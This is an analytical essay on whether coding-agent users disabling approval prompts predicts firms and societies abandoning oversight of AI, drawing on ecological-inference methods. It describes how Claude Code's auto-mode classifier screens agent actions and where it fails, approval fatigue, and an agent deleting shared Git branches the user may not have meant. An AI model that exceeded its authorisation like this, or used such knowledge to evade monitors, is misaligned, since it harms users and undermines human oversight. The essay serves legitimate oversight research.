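# Inferring institutional oversight of AI from individual users' approval settings

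## Approval settings, human oversight and the two predictions

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by acting on a computer. It reads and edits files, runs commands and contacts other services until it has finished a task that a person described in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Because a wrong command can destroy work or send private data to a stranger, most of these products can stop and ask a person for approval before they act, though many users switch this off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems it surveyed.

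Some observers take users' habit of switching off approval as an early sign of how firms, and eventually whole societies, will treat human oversight of AI. Others answer that institutions contain the risk by other means. They disagree about whether what a person does with a setting in a terminal window predicts what a bank or a legislature will do. The prediction also rests on a loose description, because "switching off approval" covers several quite different arrangements.

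### What the prompt asks and what the settings change

A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in Manual mode and asks it to fix a failing login test and then clean up old Git branches, which are separate lines of work on the code. Some branches are on the developer's laptop, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. Manual mode lets the agent read the project's files without approval, but a prompt appears when it proposes an edit and another before it runs the tests. The agent then lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and writes a command to delete them. A third prompt shows that command. The developer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind.

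Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes the deletion among examples adapted from the company's internal incident log, and notes that the user may have meant only the local branches.

When an approval prompt appears, the developer sees a command and has to work out its consequences alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approval covers whatever code the script contains. A single request to reorganise a login module can also set off dozens of prompts, according to Wang and colleagues.

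Auto-approve is any setting or rule that lets an agent act without a person approving each action. The mildest version is an allow-rule, which a user writes into a settings file or creates by choosing "don't ask again". Any command that matches the rule's pattern then runs without a prompt. An allow-rule can be as narrow as a single test command, but one that covers every Python command allows almost anything, since Python can run arbitrary code. In the example session, a rule that covered all Git commands would have allowed the deletion without a prompt, and the developer might remember only having approved something harmless an hour earlier.

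In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Edits inside the project folder pass without review because Git can undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. A fast first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags. Anthropic's engineers say auto mode would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The agent would then look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also suspends the broadest allow-rules, which would let the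 riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

Full bypass removes both human approval and the classifier's check. Rules that forbid particular commands still apply, and the program still prompts the user before deleting certain critical directories, unless the user has turned that off too. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can reach nothing of value. The guide also describes some intermediate modes. One accepts file edits but still prompts for most commands, another holds back edits until the user has approved a plan, and a third, for automated scripts, refuses anything that would have needed a prompt.

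A session without prompts may reflect a decision by the user, the employer or the vendor, so anyone who argues from users switching off prompts must first show that the users made that choice. In August 2026 Anthropic began to start new sessions in auto mode for subscribers on several of its plans, and its current documentation gives auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions generally. A developer who has never changed a setting therefore now works without most prompts. An organisation's administrator can also choose the mode for its users through managed settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees in this way. Administrators can also remove auto mode or full bypass altogether.

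### Human involvement and effective oversight

People use "oversight" for two things that can move in opposite directions. The narrow sense is human involvement, which means that a person looks at what the agent does. The wide sense is effective oversight, which is the chance that someone or something catches a harmful action and stops or reverses it. A permission prompt is one oversight layer, or check. Others include sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what an agent can reach), automated tests, code review and audits.

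Anthropic reports a simple case in which human involvement falls and effective oversight rises. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only the prompt's text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier let through. Together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

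The size of that gap should be generalized cautiously, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic sells the product. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas much real trouble comes from commands whose harm depends on what the user meant. On 52 such actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, and its engineers wrote that the switch is "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action carefully. Whether effective oversight rises or falls therefore depends on how the person reviewed actions before. It may fall along with involvement for a careful reviewer, while someone who approved actions without checking them had little oversight to lose.

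More human involvement can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. Each referral uses up attention, and a reviewer who has run out of it approves everything, so the safest approach is to refer only some actions. Consistent with this, Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

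The number of people who have turned off their approval prompts measures human involvement. Measuring effective oversight also requires knowing what check, if any, replaced the prompts.

### From one action to a society

The argument crosses five levels, and at each of them somebody different decides and there is something different to count.

| Level | Who decides | What one could count |
|---|---|---|
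| Action | The person at the prompt, or the classifier | Share of prompts that people approve |
| Session | Whoever chose the starting mode | Share of sessions that begin in full bypass |
| User | The developer, within the employer's limits | Share of developers with a broad allow-rule |
| Firm | Managers, security staff, administrators | No-review rate: the share of merged code changes that no human reviewed |
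| Society | Legislatures, regulators, courts, insurers | Legal duties to keep a human check; harm that reaches the public |

Public discussion easily confuses the rows. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts, that 25% of interactive sessions start in full bypass, and that 62% of users have at some time used bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures describe actions, sessions and users respectively, not firms.

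### Who draws the inference

Authors seldom describe the whole chain from a user's approval setting to a society's loss of control. Different authors cover different parts of it.

*Why Human Behavior, Not AI, Will Drive 2026's Biggest AI Failures* (2025), by the security vendor WitnessAI, makes the step from users to firms most plainly. It predicted that the human approval many organisations rely on to control agents would in 2026 "largely fail due to approval fatigue" and "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent do anything without asking. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* moves within a paragraph from an earlier figure for Claude Code, that users approve 93% of prompts, to "an industry-wide reckoning with a foundational assumption".

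Neither passage explains how a personal habit becomes a corporate one. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, offers a mechanism in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The phrase "normalization of deviance" is Diane Vaughan's, and commentators have used the idea to explain part of the Space Shuttle Challenger disaster. A team takes a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. In time, Rehberger writes, organisations "forget why the guardrails existed in the first place". Willison (2025), recommending the essay on his blog, describes the danger as an unsafe attitude that works its way into an organisation's culture. The argument is about teams, though, and would be the same if no individual had ever clicked "don't ask again".

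The largest leap from one user's approval settings to institutional oversight appears in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an Understanding AI article that rejects the inference. Its author had tested Claude Code, often failed to understand what it was asking, grew annoyed, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. The article calls this "precisely the dilemma Bengio and Hinton warned about". In a 2024 paper, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several others, wrote that companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted". This comparison treats one person's irritation and a government's strategic position as the same dilemma at two scales. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller theory of the large scale,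 arguing that people lose influence over economies and states as AI replaces their labour. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether patterns seen at work are "early, small-scale signs of a much larger problem", although those patterns concern dependence on AI rather than approval settings.

When the post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* warned in January 2026 that users who never revisit their habits can get "frog-boiled into riskier behavior", one reader replied that they had seen nobody argue that generous permissions for Claude Code would doom humanity. That seems right. The writers above treat the discarded prompt as a symptom, or a first small instance, of a pressure that also acts on institutions. Evidence that firms respond to this pressure differently from individuals would therefore undermine their argument, but evidence that the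 setting itself does little harm would not.

### What each side predicts for firms

The erosion hypothesis predicts that firms and societies will give up oversight of AI just as individual users have given up approval prompts. The best argument for it is that the same bad trade-off tempts people at every level. Checking takes time now, while the accidents it prevents are rare and, once prevented, invisible. A developer who stops checking gets more done and usually suffers nothing. A manager whose agents produce more code than reviewers can read faces the same temptation with a larger budget. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this could happen inside an organisation and calls it "oversight saturation". Approval becomes a reflex, and reviewers disengage and eventually lose the skill to judge the work, all of which can go on long before a failure exposes it. Even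 a record with few objections would prove little, because reviewers may have become acquiescent while the agents stayed the same, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Competition adds to the pressure, since those who cede more control to AI "win at the expense of those who don't", as Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

The testable form of the hypothesis is that, over the next few years, firms that rely on agents will let a growing share of the agents' work take effect with no human check and will not install an equally good check in its place, so a growing share of harmful actions will go uncaught. It also includes the predictions that cautious industries will follow careless ones after a delay, and that rules tightened after an accident will loosen again. The condition about replacement is essential because without it, a firm's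 adoption of auto mode would be enough to confirm the hypothesis.

The institutional-containment reply is that firms, regulators and insurers keep oversight effective through other layers, whatever individual users do. Understanding AI supports this with examples from ordinary practice. Organisations have always delegated work to people they could not fully trust, so they built defences. Git makes edits reversible, automated tests catch faults, an experienced developer can reject a change, and a cautious release goes to perhaps one percent of users first. Firms use more of these defences when a failure would be more serious for them, so a video game startup may skip formal review while a hospital system tests for months. Granola's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* makes a similar argument about access. Nobody approves each script that an employee runs. Access policies,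 which "don't get tired", are enforced by the services the script contacts, which check what that employee may do.

On this view, approval prompts can disappear while firms catch the same share of harmful actions or a larger one. It implies that firms will strengthen other safeguards as prompting declines, that firms with the most to lose will remain the strictest, and that controls tightened after an accident will stay tight. The Understanding AI article also forecasts that humans will keep reviewing high-stakes decisions, because the people who sign them off face legal and professional consequences. This forecast about human involvement is separate and could be wrong even if the rest of the reply is right.

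A fall in approval prompts fits both predictions equally well. The predictions differ only on whether something of equal value replaces the prompts at the level of the firm.

Both predictions can also be wrong. Management might cut reviewers to save money while developers keep reading every prompt. The institution would then have caused oversight to decline, and users' habits would have given no warning. Or automated checks might replace people and work well. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, expects AI to become better than people at supervising AI. If so, the share of harmful actions caught would rise, contrary to the erosion hypothesis, and the improvement might come from a vendor's default setting, with very little done by firms, regulators and insurers.

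Wang and colleagues doubt that full automation is possible. Some decisions depend on what the user wanted, and no model can supply information that the request left out. Anthropic's account of its own classifier supports them. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Another problem is knowing whether the automated check works. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that their staff may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. A firm in that position might not be able to tell whether its oversight is very good or very poor.

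## What it takes to infer a group's behaviour from its members' behaviour

Predicting what firms will do from what individual users do is a cross-level inference, which means a conclusion about one level based on data about another. Sociologists and epidemiologists have studied these inferences since the mid-twentieth century. They have named the two main errors and worked out when a result at one level also holds at another. Their examples concern literacy and heart disease, but the reasoning applies almost unchanged to approval settings.

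### Immigrants and literacy in 1930

The classic case is a 1950 paper by the American sociologist William Robinson, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used 1930 United States census figures for everyone aged ten and over. About 9.9% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of native-born residents. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive but weak, at 0.118 on a scale from −1 to 1. Robinson then compared each state's percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterate residents. Across states, the correlation was −0.526, so states with a higher share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Researchers who rechecked the work in 2011 found that Robinson had used the wrong state data and put the correct figure at −0.46, which is still negative.

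Both correlations are real. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013) explain in *Elliptical Insights* that immigrants tended to settle in regions where literacy was already above average. Concluding from the state figures that immigrants read better than natives would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which is wrongly assuming that a relation found among groups holds among individuals. "Ecological" here refers to collective units, such as areas or institutions.

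Robinson traced the problem to arithmetic. A state's totals show how many of its people are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but they don't determine how many are both, and the relation among individuals depends on that number. Suppose the vendor of a coding agent reports that half of all sessions run on auto-approve and that one session in a hundred ends in an incident. Those totals would be the same whether every incident happened in an auto-approved session or none did.

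The size of the groups also affects the result. When Robinson merged the states into nine large regions, the correlation strengthened from −0.526 to −0.619, although the people were the same. An analyst could likewise get two different answers from one set of sessions by comparing coding teams and then whole firms. Wakefield (2009), in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs*, read Robinson's paper as showing that group data can reveal individual relations only in very rare situations.

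### The same mistake in the other direction

The erosion hypothesis mostly reasons in the opposite direction, from individuals to firms and societies. This risks the atomistic fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relation found among individuals also holds among groups. Friendly and his co-authors, who cite Hayward Alker's 1969 work for the idea, use heart disease as an example. Even if people with higher incomes die of it less often within each country, it doesn't follow that richer countries have less of it, because they may also have more fast food and larger portions, which affect everyone who lives there. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for people who study how organisations take up new practices, gives the same warning about organisations.

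In *Bringing context back into epidemiology*, Diez-Roux (1998) criticised the assumption, common in epidemiology, that the characteristics of individuals alone can explain how disease spreads across a population. She argued that researchers also need variables that describe the group. Some of these variables have no individual version. In *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, Loney and Nagelkerke (2014) give the example of whether somebody lives in a democracy.

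A firm's rule that a human must review every code change is a variable of this kind. Individual developers don't have their own values of it that an analyst could average. The erosion hypothesis predicts that firms will abandon such rules or stop enforcing them. Someone with authority has to decide on that change, or at least allow it, so it isn't a sum of individual settings. An argument from users to firms therefore has to explain how users' habits affect what that person does, and data about users can't show this, no matter how good the data are.

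Researchers who look only at individuals can attribute to them differences that are partly due to their group. Robinson's own census data later provided an example. *Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed the data with a model that included each person's race and birthplace and whether their state had Jim Crow laws that segregated education. Illiteracy differed greatly between states, and differences in who lived where could not account for this. The segregation laws had strong effects, most of all on Black residents, and the individual-level links between race or birthplace and illiteracy weakened considerably once the model allowed for differences between states.

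Approval settings are easy to misread in the same way, because readers can't tell from a log of sessions without approval prompts whether an administrator or the employees chose the setting.

The argument from users to firms is also open to the ecological fallacy, because vendors publish pooled data. Anthropic's figure for sessions that start in full bypass, for example, combines sessions from many firms with those of people who have no employer. To predict a bank's behaviour from this figure, one has to infer how individual users behave, and then infer from those users how the firms that employ them behave.

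### Slopes within firms and between firms

A short equation shows what the upward step requires. Let *y* be the number of incidents per 1,000 sessions. Let *x* be 1 for a session that runs on auto-approve and 0 for one in which the user approves each action. Let *m* be the share of the firm's sessions that run on auto-approve. Then:

*y* = *a* + *W*(*x* − *m*) + *Bm* + error

The within-firm slope, *W*, is the difference in incidents between auto-approved and manual sessions in the same firm. A study of individual developers would estimate *W*. A forecast about firms requires the between-firm slope, *B*, which is the difference in average incidents between a firm where every session runs on auto-approve and one where none does.

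The contextual effect is *C* = *B* − *W*. Substituting *W* + *C* for *B* turns the equation into *y* = *a* + *Wx* + *Cm* + error, so *C* measures how the outcome varies with the firm's overall level of auto-approve among sessions with the same setting. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) uses the same identity for survey data, where the group effect equals the individual association plus the contextual part. Despite its name, *C* may not be an effect of auto-approve, because it also includes the influence of anything else that differs between firms with high and low shares, such as their security budgets.

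The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh showed in 1978 that the within-group and between-group slopes are equal when the group's average of *x* has no effect on *y* with each individual's own *x* held fixed (*C* = 0 in the notation above). *Assessing Differences Between Grouped and Individual-Level Regression Coefficients* (Burstein, 1978) calls this approach the X-rule and finds that it predicted the distortion from grouping slightly more accurately than a rival method.

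The condition is hard to meet for coding agents. A developer who reads every approval prompt would have to face the same risk in a firm where all her colleagues auto-approve as in a firm where none of them do. The condition fails if her colleagues' agents can damage servers she shares, or if the firms that auto-approve most also have the best sandboxes.

Analysts also cannot verify Firebaugh's condition from group totals alone. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) points out that fitting a line to group percentages makes the leftover errors uncorrelated with the explanatory percentage whether or not the condition holds, so those errors cannot reveal a violation. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) states that contextual effects also bias ecological regression, the standard method for estimating individual relations from group totals. Checking whether the condition holds requires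 data that record both the individual and the firm.

### How the sign can reverse

Two hypothetical firms run the same number of sessions. Firm A has no sandbox, and its developers use auto-approve in 20% of sessions. Firm B has a sandbox, and its developers use auto-approve in 80%.

| | Firm A, no sandbox | Firm B, sandbox | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions on auto-approve | 20% | 80% | 50% |
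| Incidents per 1,000 manual sessions | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Incidents per 1,000 auto-approved sessions | 14 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions overall | 10.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

Auto-approve is associated with 4 more incidents per 1,000 sessions within Firm A and 1 more within Firm B. Yet the firm that uses auto-approve four times as much has about a quarter of the incidents. The average within-firm slope is +2.5, while the between-firm slope is −13.3 (a fall of 8 incidents over a rise of 60 percentage points). The contextual effect is therefore about −15.8, which in this example is due to the sandbox.

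The right slope to use for a forecast depends on what else changes. If Firm A's developers move to 80% auto-approve and the firm changes nothing, its rate rises from 10.8 to 13.2. If the firm also installs Firm B's sandbox at the same time, its rate falls to 2.8. The contextual effect is large and negative if the institutional-containment reply is right, and close to zero or positive if the erosion hypothesis is right.

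It could easily be positive. Suppose Firm B had no sandbox and had also stopped reviewing code because nobody expected a human to check anything, and that it had 20 incidents per 1,000 manual sessions and 21 per 1,000 auto-approved ones. Its average would be 20.8, nearly double Firm A's. A study of individual developers would still find that auto-approve adds only 1 incident per 1,000 sessions at Firm B and 4 at Firm A. It would miss most of the damage, which affects careful and careless developers alike.

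The last column of the table shows what a vendor would see if it pooled the sessions and ignored the firms. Auto-approved sessions are riskier than manual ones in both firms, but they look safer in the pooled data, with 5.2 incidents against 8.4, because most of them come from the firm with a sandbox and most manual sessions come from the firm without one. In general, a pooled slope is a weighted average of the within-group and between-group slopes, a standard result that *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) restates. The weights are the shares of the variation in *x* within and between groups. Here 64% lies within firms and 36% between them, so the pooled slope is 0.64 × 2.5 + 0.36 × (−13.3), or −3.2. A developer can't reliably infer her own risk from this slope, and a firm can't use it to predict what will happen if its developers change their settings.

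Such a reversal occurred in graduate admissions for 1973 at the University of California, Berkeley, which was accused of bias against women. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives figures for six departments, which together admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants. Four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

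Two further problems would remain even if a vendor published figures for each firm. The first is that there may be too few firms. Diez-Roux (2000), in *Multilevel Analysis in Public Health Research*, warns that the power to detect group effects depends strongly on how many groups a study includes. A million sessions from ten firms give a precise estimate of the within-firm slope, but only ten observations for questions about firms. Failing to find differences between those ten firms would be weak evidence that firms don't differ.

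The within-firm slope may also be misleading, because developers choose their own settings. Loney and Nagelkerke discuss a parallel problem with bicycle helmets. People who wear them are probably more careful cyclists, so a simple comparison of injuries would attribute some of the effect of their caution to the helmet. With auto-approve, the bias could go in either direction. Experienced developers may be the first to switch off prompts and also the least likely to start a destructive task, which would make auto-approve look safer than it is. Careless developers may also switch them off early, which would make it look more dangerous.

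A change imposed on everyone can help separate the effect of a setting from differences between the people who choose it, as a compulsory helmet law does for helmets. A vendor's new default might do the same, provided it changes nothing except the setting. Australia's helmet law didn't meet that condition, because it also changed who cycled. Surveys found that, after helmets became compulsory, the number of children cycling fell by more than twice as much as the number of children wearing helmets rose.

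### When people react to one another

Even a perfect estimate of how auto-approve affects one developer might not predict its effect on a firm. Diez-Roux (2000) observes that much research treats a population as a collection of independent individuals. Infection is a counterexample, since a person's risk depends on how many others already carry the disease. A person's habits can also depend on how many others share them.

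In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people have made the same choice, such as joining a riot. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before they joined too. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot even if nobody else does. He calculates the riot's final size by starting with the instigators, adding everyone whose threshold has now been met, and repeating that step until nobody else joins.

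In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts the riot. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone, because everybody else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, so a survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two crowds.

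The same thing can happen to a review habit. Suppose two firms each have 100 developers who read their colleagues' agent-written changes before merging them, and each developer will stop once enough others have stopped. The firms have almost the same mix of diligent and impatient developers. At one firm, a single developer stops and within weeks nobody reads the changes. At the other, one developer stops and the remaining 99 carry on. You could not tell the firms apart by averaging their developers' attitudes, or by counting who had stopped on the first day, when the count at each firm was one.

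Under the erosion hypothesis, collapse could therefore come suddenly, after a long period of reassuring individual data. A small intervention could also prevent it. A manager who persuades the second developer in the chain to keep reading preserves the habit in 98 others, at least until that developer leaves.

Evenly spaced thresholds are contrived, and developers watch their own team more than the whole firm. The example shows that averages can be a bad guide to what a group will do, not that review habits are about to collapse. A cascade also requires people to see one another's choices. Colleagues can see in a shared repository that someone approved a thousand-line change within a minute, but they won't know about a setting on that person's laptop unless the two of them talk about it. Imitation is therefore more plausible for code review than for approval prompts. If more people click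 "don't ask again", they may each have become annoyed by the same product independently.

People can also affect one another without imitation when they share a limited resource. Suppose ten developers each produce 8 changes a day and the firm's reviewers can read 100. If one developer switches to auto-approve and doubles her output, the total is 88 and the reviewers still read everything. An experiment on her alone would find that auto-approve had no effect on review. But if all ten do the same, the total is 160, the reviewers can't read 60 of the changes, and the firm's no-review rate rises from zero to 37.5%.

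### Six assumptions

Inferring the oversight that firms and societies will keep, based on users' approval settings, requires six assumptions. Each can fail in ways that make the erosion of oversight either milder or worse than the settings suggest.

1. The setting measures supervision. A developer on auto-approve may read every change carefully before merging it, in which case the setting understates how closely she supervises the agent. Another may keep the prompts on and approve them unread, and then the setting overstates it.

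2. The users in the data represent firms' use of agents. Hobbyists with nothing to lose may switch off prompts more readily than bank employees do. On the other hand, a figure for interactive sessions leaves out agents that a firm runs with nobody at the keyboard, where no one was ever going to see a prompt.

3. Other layers do not compensate. A sandbox or a test suite may catch what the user no longer looks at. It is also possible for the layers to weaken together, for instance when reviewers relax because they believe that an automated check has already dealt with the dangerous cases.

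4. Individual effects add up. If they don't, a firm may keep its review habit although many of its members are tempted to drop it, or lose it although hardly anyone seemed to be.

5. Institutions do not change their rules in response. An administrator who learns that half the staff use full bypass can remove the option. She can also conclude that human approval was always a formality and delete the requirement from the firm's policy, which turns a private habit into an official one.

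6. The mix of firms and the law stay stable. If Firm B in the example above doubles its number of sessions, the pooled share on auto-approve rises from 50% to 60% and pooled incidents fall from 6.8 to about 5.5 per 1,000, although no developer has changed a setting. This is a composition effect: the average changes because of a change in who is counted. It can hide decline too, as when cautious firms start to use agents and keep the average steady while the early adopters grow careless. Legislatures, meanwhile, can impose a duty to keep a human check or repeal one.

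Even a claim about firms today depends on the assumptions about measurement and representation. The stability assumption matters mainly for forecasts, and it matters more for longer ones. Compensation and institutional response overlap, because a firm often adds one safeguard when it learns that people have stopped using another, but each needs separate evidence. A firm may have had a good sandbox for years for reasons unrelated to how people handle approval prompts, so the sandbox is weak evidence of how the firm will react to the next bad habit.

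Some versions of the erosion argument need fewer of these assumptions. If users and institutions merely respond to the same pressure to save time, individual effects don't have to add up, because users' behaviour isn't what changes the institutions' behaviour. But the atomistic fallacy applies again, with *x* now the pressure to save time and *y* the amount of checking. Even if developers in a hurry check less than their unhurried colleagues, the firms under the most pressure could check more if they also have demanding customers and expensive failures. The common-pressure argument therefore depends heavily on how institutions respond, and the evidence for that has to come from institutions.

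If an assumption behind the prediction fails, there is one less reason to believe the prediction, but it could still be true. For example, if auto-approve settings turn out to be a poor measure of supervision, a high share of users on auto-approve is no longer evidence that firms will give up oversight, though they might still do so.

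## What usage records show about individual users

Vendors can log a user's approval setting exactly, but it is much harder to record how closely that user supervises the agent. Inferring firms' oversight from individual users' settings assumes that the settings indicate how closely users supervise. Usage data and surveys from 2026 suggest that they are a poor indicator, and since August 2026 the setting often doesn't show what the user chose.

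### Experience, auto-approve and interruptions

The most detailed records come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code sessions and of agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Claude Code then started new users in Manual mode, so a session without approval prompts usually meant somebody had changed a setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

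Anthropic also measured how often users interrupted Claude Code during a turn, the period from when it starts on a request until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

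That may be right, but the two curves aren't enough to establish it. Each curve is an average over all users at a given level of experience, so inferring that the people who auto-approve are the people who interrupt would be an ecological fallacy. For example, experienced users might interrupt 5% of turns in their auto-approved sessions, the same rate as newcomers overall, and just under 12% in their other sessions. If 40% of their turns were in auto-approved sessions, their average would still be 9%, and the whole increase over newcomers would come from sessions that still had approval prompts.

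Many interruptions have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by motive. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favorably, as a sign that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

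The rise in auto-approve may be partly a composition effect. The curve covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to start about five a day. The far end of the curve therefore represents unusually heavy users, while people who open Claude Code once a week appear only at the beginning. If heavy users were more likely to auto-approve from their first week, the average would rise with session count even if nobody's habits changed.

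Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have needed to step in less because the agent made fewer mistakes, so changes in the number of interventions don't directly measure how closely people supervise it.

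Users who switch off approval prompts can still make some decisions, because Claude Code can stop on its own to ask a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of these stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 11% were requests for approval or confirmation.

### Review that the logs miss

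The February study also covers other companies' agents that use Claude through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email, and had Claude classify them. A human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

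80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

These figures could overstate or understate human involvement. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude's findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some of its findings of involvement were wrong. For example, a customer's message may only be material for the agent to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But it can see little of the systems its customers build around the model, and people may review an agent's work later, outside the logs. A bank's agent might prepare a payment that looks fully autonomous to Anthropic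 even though two employees must later sign it.

This blind spot is the study's most serious limitation for the argument about institutions, because later review is one of the layers the institutional-containment reply relies on. Similarly, Claude Code's session data can show that a developer approved nothing during a session, but not that a colleague reviewed the result the next morning.

The sample also gives more weight to long jobs because it counts each call separately, so an agent that makes 500 edits counts far more than one that books a table in three steps. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real work from tests, and it suspects that several of the riskiest groups of actions were security evaluations.

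### Approving 97% of prompts

In its August 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through prompts by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because a person who reads every prompt will also approve 97% if only three in a hundred ask for something they don't want. The rate can also rise because the agent proposes fewer bad commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a second agent judges any action that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the second agent approved 713 of the 720 actions sent to it, or 99%, even though it assessed every one. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, gives better evidence of inattention.

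The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. Independent logs fit this pattern. In *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers almost two million tool calls by coding agents, the call that presents a finished plan makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent stops. *SWE-chat* interprets this as a sign that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to execution.

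Part of the gap between 39% and 3% must exist because plans give users more to disagree about than individual steps do. A user can dislike a plan's design without thinking it dangerous, but few people have opinions about how an agent lists the files in a folder. Still, a developer who argues over the plan and then auto-approves every step is supervising the agent, and the approval setting doesn't show this.

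Anthropic also reports in the August post that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which has much the same effect. It isn't clear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. If they cover all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything, whereas if they cover only those with rules, about a quarter of all users did.

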